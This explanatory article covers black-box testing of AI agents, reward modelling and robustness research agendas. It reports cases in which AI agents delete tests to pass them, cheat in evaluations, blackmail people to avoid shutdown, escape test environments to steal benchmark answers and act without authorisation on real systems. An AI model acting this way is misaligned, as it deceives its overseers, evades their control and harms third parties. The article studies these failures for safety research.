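# Black-box testing and causal analysis of AI agent failures

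## What is an agent failure, and what can be seen from outside?

Black-box testing of AI agents studies when, how often and why an agent fails, using only its behaviour as evidence. A tester puts the agent into chosen situations and records what it does, without looking at its neural network's weights (the numbers set by training) or activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). Causal analysis adds experiments in which the tester changes one part of a situation and compares the results. Engineers worked this way before language models could act as agents. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes such methods for self-driving cars, robots and aircraft collision-avoidance systems.

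*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that adaptively performs complex tasks, uses tools and interacts with its environment, with little or no human oversight. The lack of oversight makes agent failures more harmful, because an agent's wrong action takes effect at once, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm when a person acts on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) notes that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

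### One bug, one run

Suppose a web shop has a bug that applies a discount code twice if the customer reloads the page. The shop's developer gives the bug to a coding agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, edit them and run commands. The shop's code comes with tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should, and one of them fails because of the bug. The agent reads the bug report, opens a file, changes a line, runs the tests and reads the result. It keeps working until it stops with a message saying it has finished.

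The agent's environment consists of the files, the command line and the tests. An observation is what the environment returns after each action. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has seen so far. A language-model agent's policy assigns probabilities to possible actions, so the same history can lead to different next steps. During training, developers score behaviour with a number, called the reward, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A run, also called a rollout, trajectory or episode, is one complete attempt, from the bug report to the closing message.

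Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, write a run as four equations that repeat at every step *t*:

$$w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \omega) \qquad o_t = O(w_t, \omega)$$
$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, \omega) \qquad a_t = A(m_t, \omega)$$

Here *w* is the state of the world (the shop's files), *o* is the observation, *m* is the agent's memory and *a* is its action. The functions *M* and *A* together form the policy. All randomness comes from the random seed ω, so a tester can repeat a run by keeping ω fixed, or sample the agent's possible behavior again by drawing a new ω.

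A transcript is the written record of an agent's run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes each step as containing the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took and the observation that followed. Many failures show up only in the transcript. Agents often take more than 40 steps to resolve a problem in a software project, and an instruction misread at the start may do no visible harm until the end.

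### Four kinds of failure

Corso and colleagues define a failure as any violation of a stated specification. In aviation, the specification can be exact. For example, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. A successful bug fix is harder to specify because many different repairs would be acceptable, so testers of language-model agents often ask a narrower question that a judge can answer from the transcript, such as whether the agent deleted a test.

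Suppose the developer comes back to find that every test passes, but the test that used to fail is gone and the discount still applies twice.

The agent may have tried to move the test to another file, got the command wrong and lost the test. This would be a failure of capability, which a better model or a better editing tool would probably prevent.

The objective may also have been wrong. If training rewarded the agent for finishing with no failing tests, deleting a test earns the same reward as fixing the bug. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes this idea precise with a set of tiny board-like worlds. Each world has a reward function *R*, which the agent observes, and a performance function *R\**, which is hidden from the agent and captures what the designers want. Where *R* and *R\** differ, the world poses a specification problem. In the shop, *R* counts passing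 tests and *R\** measures whether customers pay the right price. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on *R* at the expense of *R\**.

Where *R* and *R\** are identical and the agent still does badly, for instance because conditions have changed since training, Leike and colleagues speak of a robustness problem. Imagine that in most projects the agent trained on, a folder named "old tests" held leftovers that any tidy programmer would remove. In this shop it holds the tests that matter. (Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini later set a third area, assurance, beside specification and robustness in the inaugural post of the *new deepmind ai safety research blog*.)

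The last possibility is that the developer had written "do not change the tests", the instruction was in the agent's context, and the agent deleted the test anyway. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, call this unsanctioned behaviour, meaning that the model acts on its own in ways that violate norms or human intentions. They avoid "misaligned" because it would imply that the model has different values from humans, which they regard as one prominent explanation among several for what they observed.

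The four kinds of failure can overlap. An act is "unsanctioned" if people did not allow it, but it may still come from a bad reward or a misread instruction. The line between specification and robustness failures is also unclear. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of systems that competently pursue the wrong goal despite a correct specification, because that goal happened to produce good results in training. The paper classifies these as robustness failures. A tester who sees an agent do whatever it takes to pass tests cannot distinguish such a case from a faulty reward without knowing what the training rewarded, and outsiders often do not know this.

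The cause of the deletion matters because it affects what happens next. A failure of capability should become less common on easier bugs and with stronger models. A faulty reward may do more damage with a more capable agent, which finds the loophole more often. The mistake about the folder will recur in any project with that layout, but not in others. Making the tests read-only prevents this particular deletion whatever its cause, but if the agent ignored one prohibition, it may ignore others.

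A good outcome can have the wrong cause too. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests four language models in text versions of the gridworlds. One world tests whether an agent will accept being switched off. A tile marked "I" may halt the agent for the rest of the run, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a near-perfect hidden score of 41, but its written reasoning showed that it walked into the "I" because it mistook it for an object to collect. This mistake can't be seen from the score, and the model might have scored worse if the tile had been marked differently.

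In another of their worlds, a boat race, an agent is supposed to drive laps around a circuit but can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over one tile. Without a description of the task, the sister model Qwen3-235B-Instruct got a hidden score of −9, where about 45 was attainable. When told to complete laps, it scored 22, so the missing instruction explains only part of the failure. The model also looks at least partly incapable, although Çağatan and Zhao read the −9 as a clear exploit. Its visible reward was negative too, at −20, so it failed to collect even the reward it was supposedly exploiting.

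*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts failures by where they appear in the transcript rather than by cause. Its categories are reasoning, control flow (stopping too early, or repeating a step endlessly) and action. These labels help an engineer find where to look, but they don't distinguish the four stories about the deleted test, because the deletion would appear at the same place in each.

### The ladder of access

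How well a tester can distinguish between possible explanations for a failure depends on what the tester is allowed to do. The most limited tester can see only the agent's outputs. In that case, the developer reads the final code and the closing message, and if she checks the tests, she learns that this agent can delete a test.

By running an agent repeatedly from the same starting point, a developer can learn whether a behaviour occurs in three runs out of a hundred or in sixty. Repeated runs also reveal differences that an average hides. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of all runs, but one always solves the same half of the tasks while the other has an even chance on every task. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish them with a measure of consistency, $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ averaged over tasks, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of successful runs on a task. The first agent scores 1 and the second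 0. The developer can know which tasks to keep for herself only if she is using the first agent. Repetition takes time, and outside testers may have little of it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two organisations had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice, by contrast, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

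At the next level of access, the tester controls the environment and can start running experiments. The tester builds copies of the shop, each with one change, such as a renamed folder, a missing instruction about tests, or a command that times out. If renaming the folder stops the deletions, the robustness explanation becomes much more plausible.

A tester who can also restore and branch a run can go back to the moment before the deletion and let the agent continue from there, either many times or with a single observation changed. The simulator that Déletang and colleagues describe can rewind a run, change its random seed and start a new branch at any step. This works because their agents and environments are programs whose randomness the tester controls. With a commercial language model, the tester can usually restore the files and the conversation but not the random draws, and Huo and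 colleagues find that current testing frameworks give limited support for replaying or even logging those draws. A branch is then a new sample from the same point, which is still enough to compare rates.

Visible reasoning, the text that many models produce before they act, is a somewhat different kind of evidence because a tester may have it without any control over the environment. It exposed the misread tile, and it can also help distinguish a refusal or a deliberately weak performance from real inability. However, the reasoning is itself an output of the policy, and the stated reason may not be what caused the behavior.

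All of this counts as black-box access in the usual schemes, which focus on what a tester may do to the model more than on the world around it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients (which indicate how a small change to the network would alter its output). Grey-box access is anything partial, such as access to the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next word. The boundaries differ between schemes. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on the tester's own data, is white-box for Casper and colleagues and mostly grey-box for Charnock and colleagues, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies custom fine-tuning as "outside-the-box" access, together with training data and source code.

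### Why test from outside, and what to ask

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that companies often restrict external evaluators to black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* called access to model internals "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

There are better reasons to test an agent from outside than having no other choice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that an auditor needs no new test when developers change a model's architecture, so long as the types of input and output stay the same. Having the weights may not help much either. Corso and colleagues also count a system as a black box when its workings are known but too complex to reason about, and they include networks with millions or billions of parameters. Finally, the harm lies in the agent's behaviour, such as deleting a database, regardless of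 its internal activations.

The results of black-box audits may not match behaviour in practice. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is therefore too strong in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful".

The methods answer four different questions, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. One question is whether the agent can fail. A single bad run is enough to show that it can, if the requirement is that something never happens. For example, one run in which the agent deletes a test refutes "the agent never deletes a test", but no finite run can refute "the agent eventually fixes the bug".

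How often does it fail? Corso and colleagues define the failure probability as

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

where **x** stands for the circumstances of a run, drawn at random according to how likely they are in real use, *f*(**x**) for the run that results and ψ for the requirement. The term inside the brackets is 1 when the run violates the requirement and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of runs that fail. The number depends on the circumstances as much as on the agent. A tester who hunts for the worst shop imaginable has learned that deletion is possible and nothing about its frequency in ordinary shops.

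A tester needs comparisons to find out why an agent fails. Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of a model that resists being shut down in a scenario that researchers designed to provoke resistance. The model may have a general tendency towards self-preservation, or it may do almost anything if a scenario is designed carefully enough. Running the same scenario with and without the threat to the model helps to distinguish between these explanations.

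The obvious way to find out what would prevent a failure is to apply a remedy and rerun the same situations, but a lower failure rate can mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues imagine a newly trained model that interferes with shutdown less than other models do. Training may have weakened its self-preservation, or may only have taught it not to interfere with any procedure that humans have set up. Both explanations fit the test results, but they imply different behavior when the model faces a threat that looks nothing like a shutdown.

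## Why do research agendas on reward modelling and robustness call for such tests?

The shop's developer might try to prevent the deletions by taking points off the reward for every test that disappears. An agent can then leave the test in place but empty it, or write code that recognises the test and returns the expected price. She can penalise those tricks too, but only after she has thought of them.

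Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start from this difficulty. A game comes with a score, whereas in most real work the objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the work done. They propose that developers train a second network, the reward model, to learn those intentions from human judgements, and then train the agent on the reward model's scores. (Jan Leike had also led the gridworlds paper a year earlier.)

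### From judgements to rewards

The agent attempts the task several times. The user gives feedback on some of these runs, for example by choosing the better of two. The reward model trains on this feedback until its scores match it. The agent then trains on those scores by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. While the agent learns and its behaviour changes, the user keeps judging new runs and the reward model keeps training on those judgments.

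When the feedback consists of comparisons, developers commonly assume that a person prefers run *A* to run *B* with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where *r*(*A*) is the reward model's total score for run *A*. Training adjusts *r* to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If people prefer an honest repair to a deleted test in 95 of 100 comparisons, the honest repair ends up about three points ahead. If nobody has ever judged a run in which the agent empties a test, the score for that run depends on how the network extrapolates from others.

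The scheme assumes that a network can learn what users want with enough accuracy, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, the developer may not know how to repair the discount bug, but she can tell whether a customer paid the right price.

Leike and colleagues also argue that a suitable reward function exists. Let *H* be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended. If *H* is not empty, one can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to *H*, and an agent that maximises this reward will stay in *H*. The paper acknowledges that this does not show whether anyone could learn such a function from a realistic amount of feedback.

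Keeping the reward model separate from the agent helps with diagnosis, because the developer can have the reward model score the run in which the test disappeared. A tester who sees only the agent can't do this. A high score means the reward model is wrong, while a low score points to the agent, which has not learned to do what the reward model scores highly.

### Agents that help with the judging

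Some results are too long or too technical for a person to judge alone. In recursive reward modelling, developers train a first agent, $A_1$, from unaided human judgements on a simple task. $A_1$ then helps people judge the work of $A_2$, which helps them judge $A_3$, and so on. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, developers would first train assistants for easier jobs, such as summarising a plot, checking spelling or describing how a character develops.

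The paper draws an analogy with mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With known methods, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time, but anyone can check a proposed trip quickly. The analogy makes the second assumption more plausible, although a novel has no such exact check.

If the people and their assistants overlook an aspect of the result, the next agent may push that aspect in any direction. One agent's mistakes could also cause larger mistakes when its successor is trained. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors would grow or shrink from one step to the next.

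### Where a learned reward goes wrong

The paper lists five challenges. The *amount of feedback* needed may be more than people can provide. The *feedback distribution*, or the range of situations that people have judged, may leave out situations that the agent will reach. *Reward hacking* includes reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Unacceptable outcomes*, such as a robot injuring someone, are so harmful that the agent has to avoid them without ever having tried them. The *reward-result gap* is the difference between the reward model and the objective that the agent seems to pursue, judging by its behaviour. Even with a correct reward, an agent may explore too little during training or meet conditions that it has not learned to handle.

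An Atari experiment by Borja Ibarz and others, which Leike and colleagues reproduce, shows reward gaming directly. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. During training, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score plummeted.

The ten proposed remedies address different challenges:

| Remedy | How it works | Challenges it addresses |
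|---|---|---|
| Online feedback | People keep judging runs while the agent trains | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward hacking |
| Off-policy feedback | People judge situations that the agent has not reached | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
| Existing data | The reward model also learns from video and prose that people have already made | Amount of feedback |
| Hierarchical feedback | People judge details and overall plans separately | Amount of feedback |
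| Natural language | People say what they want in words | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | The agent predicts what a plan would lead to, and the reward model scores the prediction | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
| Side-constraints | A separate model blocks dangerous actions | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
| Adversarial training | People or agents search for failures, and the user's verdicts on them join the training data | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes, reward-result gap |
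| Uncertainty estimates | The reward model signals where its scores are unreliable, so the agent can ask or act cautiously | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward-result gap |
| Inductive bias | Designers choose networks that extrapolate more sensibly | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward-result gap |

Online feedback is the most direct answer to the Atari result, because people can give a trick a low rating as soon as they see the agent using it, provided they recognise it as a trick. Blocking an action can work better than penalising it, since an agent may accept a penalty now for a larger reward later, but blocking requires someone to know which actions are dangerous.

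Outside tests are needed because these problems combine. A reward model is least reliable in situations that nobody has judged. Reinforcement learning moves the agent towards whatever scores highest, including runs that score highly by mistake, and a stronger agent is better at finding such runs. Checking the reward model on a random sample of old runs may therefore miss the errors that matter most, because the sample comes from before the agent found them. A tester has to observe the trained agent in situations that differ from its training.

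A reward model can also give the right score for the wrong reason. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that current methods often learn correlations in human feedback instead of its causes. For example, if the good repairs that people approved usually came with a long explanation, the reward model might favour long explanations. A tester could check this by adding a long explanation to a bad repair and seeing whether the score goes up.

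Leike and colleagues name five ways to establish trust in a trained agent: design choices, testing, interpretability (explaining how a network works in terms people can understand), formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) and theoretical guarantees about the training method. For testing, they suggest held-out data for both the reward model and the agent, specially built simulated environments, and attackers who try to make the agent misbehave. One check compared learned rewards with the true score in nine Atari games. The two agreed well in Beamrider, Hero and Q\*bert, but poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, so agreement in one game did not guarantee agreement in another. They also imagine "safety certificates" that could convince a third party to trust an agent, such as a score on a secret test suite held by someone other than the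 developer.

### What the robustness agendas asked for

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sets out five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful results that a system's designer did not intend. It illustrates them with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is faster (a side effect), or switch off its vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). People can't check every object it throws away, so it has to learn from occasional checks to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper (scalable oversight). While learning to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration). It might also use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office (distributional shift).

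These agendas trace reward hacking to general causes rather than to careless designers. One cause is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A robot that cleans well usually uses a lot of bleach, but one rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

The paper proposes experiments on each problem. For side effects, it suggests a course with new obstacles in every run, so that an agent can't pass by memorising where the obstacles are. For reward hacking, it suggests environments in which an agent can distort its own perception, as well as "trip wires", loopholes that developers plant and monitor. An agent that uses one reveals something about its objective, although a very capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it.

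For distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues write $p_0$ for the distribution of situations in training and $p^*$ for the one in use. They want a system that usually performs well on $p^*$ and recognises when it is performing badly, and they call for "statistical assurances about how often" such failures will happen. One family of methods estimates performance on $p^*$ from training data by assuming that

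$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$$

so that the right answer *y* for a given input *x* is the same in both settings. The authors object that nobody can test this assumption from the data such methods have, so a system that depends on it may fail silently.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* turned several of these problems into a test suite that anyone could run. In its tomato-watering world, the agent earns reward for each tomato that looks watered, and stepping into a bucket makes them all look watered. A hidden performance function counts only the tomatoes that are actually watered. In the lava world, a bridge moves by one cell after training. The absent-supervisor world has a shortcut and a supervisor who is present in half of all runs. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there and loses 30 points for taking the shortcut only when the supervisor is present, but the hidden function deducts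 the 30 points in both cases.

Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but did poorly on the hidden function and struggled in the robustness worlds. The researchers had expected the failures on the hidden function because neither algorithm had a mechanism for dealing with it. They repeated training with 20 random seeds and removed the worst-performing quarter of the runs, which makes average scores steadier but is a poor way to study rare failures. They call the suite a minimal check, arguing that an algorithm that misbehaves in such a simple world is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one.

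*Safe Machine Learning*, the description of a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adopts the division into specification, robustness and assurance that Ortega and others made in 2018. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories. Assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling a system before and during its operation. Under robustness, the workshop asks researchers to rule out catastrophic failure or bound its probability. Under assurance, it asks them to determine whether a system works as intended before large-scale deployment, even when it has no formal specification.

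### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Agents now exploit loopholes often enough to interfere with measuring their abilities. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400). METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

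In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Its tasks require a model to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. A second language model read the transcripts and flagged such actions. Every model tested tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These rates are lower bounds because the model that read the transcripts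 may have missed some cheating.

AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and concludes that the details of training matter a good deal. But a capable model can do more damage each time it cheats. In one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. A week after AISI reported this, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and traced it to agents under test, which had acted against real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). These attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the technical report's count of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 evaluation attempts.

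Other tests give much lower rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures how often agents with tools take illegitimate shortcuts, reports exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of the tasks, so an agent can do well on this benchmark without cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which had less reinforcement learning and exploited loopholes in only 0.6% of cases. The 2018 agenda gives reason to expect this difference, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

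These percentages shouldn't be averaged together because the tests differ in what they count as cheating, how many loopholes they offer and whether the task can be completed honestly. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that testers report these conditions and the number of runs, and check whether the behaviour persists once they close the loophole.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses a method close to the trip wires proposed in 2016. It plants four types of loophole in 21 text games and runs each model five times in every environment, with three games per run. A model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another, even when both contained the same type of loophole, so a small test suite may not be enough to certify an agent.

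Developers have reduced some rates of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 document on model tests and risks, reports that Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when prompted not to hack. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 45.0% and 37.5%. But on impossible tasks in a computer's graphical interface, Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6% with such a prompt.

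In July 2026, according to *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial* (2026), Sol and an unreleased model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal benchmark answers. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI also found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. In September 2026, however, AISI found that in simulations Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These results are compatible if Astra improved in some kinds of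 situation but not others.

The 2016 worry that agents would exploit the measures people give them was therefore well founded, but the evidence about why they do so is weaker. METR and AISI define cheating by the rules of a task, so their counts do not distinguish cheating caused by a faulty reward from cheating caused by a misread instruction. In AISI's experiments, models that admitted to an action often described it as permitted, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect a genuine misunderstanding.

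### What happens when people can no longer judge?

The main objection to reward modelling is that it depends on human judgement, which may become inadequate just when agents become most dangerous. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues this in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay of November 2025. As long as a person can read a transcript and tell whether the agent misbehaved, developers can correct the fault and try again. With a system smarter than its overseers, they have no reliable way to tell. Hubinger adds that an agent may behave well wherever people can check, but for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. He considers current models pretty well aligned, but thinks developers have so far met only the easy version of both problems.

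Recursive reward modelling was an early answer to this, since each agent would extend what people can judge. Jan Leike gave a more modest answer in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. He argues that developers need an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, and do not have to align a superintelligence directly. People could still read and understand this AI's work because it would be at their own level. As evidence of progress, he notes that many models of early 2025 would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then added some targeted training data, including data for reward modelling, and the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

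Leike measures this progress mainly with automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the transcript. He calls the method very imperfect, and because it also tests models from the outside, it too can miss problems in situations nobody thought to try. The case of Sol, a few months later, also shows that progress on one company's models does not guarantee similar progress in another company's next release.

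Leike concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers, despite devoting much of its oversight research to them. He expects to work around this by focusing on research with measurable results and having models replicate the most interesting findings many times. A reader's comment under the essay objects that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human science relies on independent groups to catch each other's errors. If so, a replication by the same model would be weak evidence. The objection applies equally to the chain of assistants proposed in 2018 if the judging agents are closely related to the agent they help train.

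## How do testers search for failures?

The simplest way to look for failures is a fixed battery, a set of tasks that every agent attempts under the same conditions. The shop's developer could collect 50 old bugs and count how many an agent repairs. She could not tell from the count whether the agent would repair the same bugs tomorrow, or how it would handle a command that timed out.

### What a fixed battery can measure

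Rabanser and colleagues borrow four ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way under the same conditions, and robustness means that it still works when conditions change. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its performance, and safety means that its failures do limited harm. The researchers measure these qualities with twelve metrics, all between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

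| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, averaged over tasks, where $\hat{p}$ is the success rate on a task |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits that would turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | $e^{-CV}$, where *CV* is the standard deviation of cost, time or calls divided by the mean |
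| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompts | The same ratio when the instructions have new wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | The chance that a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
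| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of runs that break none of the stated constraints |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations that occur |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It excludes safety because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. The combined safety score, $1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$, can also hide one. An agent whose only violation in 100 runs is of the highest severity scores 0.99.

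Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and bookings. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

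Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers switched off random sampling where a model allowed it, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also ran the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction, with altered data formats, and with tools that failed 20% of the time. Agents rated their own confidence at the end of a run, and a language model looked for violations.

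Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of new models, even though accuracy rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. This may be because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in every run but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded.

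Newer models were better calibrated, but on GAIA they were no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. Such an agent could correctly report to the shop's developer that it repairs 80% of bugs but be unable to identify which repairs she should check.

Some of the metrics can be misleading. An agent that solves 20% of tasks both with and without faults gets a perfect robustness score. An agent that succeeds at random half the time has a true outcome consistency of 0, but with five runs per task it scores about 0.2 on average, because chance moves the observed success rate away from one half. With 20 runs per task, the average would be 0.05. Rabanser and colleagues used only one agent program per benchmark, and another program might have produced a different profile.

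Test batteries also become less useful over time. Anthropic points out that test questions can end up in the training data of new models, or models can become so capable that a test no longer measures anything of interest.

### Which tests deserve more runs?

Five runs are too few to find most rare failures. If an agent fails with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in *N* runs is $(1-p)^N$. For a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, this chance is 95% after five runs and 22% after 150.

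Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured the effect on two small chat models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They used 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and had an automated judge label each response. With five responses per prompt, 7.50% of Qwen's responses were unsafe. With 150 responses per prompt, the rate was 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Five responses per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the overall rate, but far too few to identify all the prompts that could produce an unsafe response.

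Running every prompt 150 times is expensive, so Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the results of the first five responses. The classifier used each prompt's wording and meaning to rank the prompts that had not yet produced a failure. Retesting the top tenth of this ranking uncovered 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with about 10% for a random tenth. For Qwen, choosing the prompts most similar to known failures worked almost as well. The shop's developer could do something similar by rerunning the agent on the bugs that most resemble the one where it deleted a test.

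The judge agreed with a human's labels on 80% of 200 responses. A prompt counted as a hidden failure if the judge flagged at least one of its 150 responses, so some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes.

### Searching for a likely failure

Repetition only explores situations that testers have already written down. An active search looks for new ones, and Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks that it can serve. Falsification looks for any circumstances **x** whose resulting run *f*(**x**) violates the requirement ψ. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the violation that is most probable in real use:

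$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}}\; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

To estimate the probability of failure, testers need either ordinary random samples or a correction such as importance sampling, in which they oversample dangerous situations and then reweight the results.

The difference between the first two tasks matters because testers can nearly always make a system fail. For example, a car can't avoid an oncoming driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment. Its designers learn more from a collision that ordinary traffic might produce.

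Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for such failures with a tester that is itself a learning agent. At each step of a simulation, it chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. It then receives the reward

$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

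where *s* is the state of the simulation, *x* is the disturbance and *p*(*x* | *s*) is how likely that disturbance would be in reality. $R_E$ is a fixed bonus. The miss distance *d* says how close the run came to failing, so even unsuccessful attempts show the tester which direction to try.

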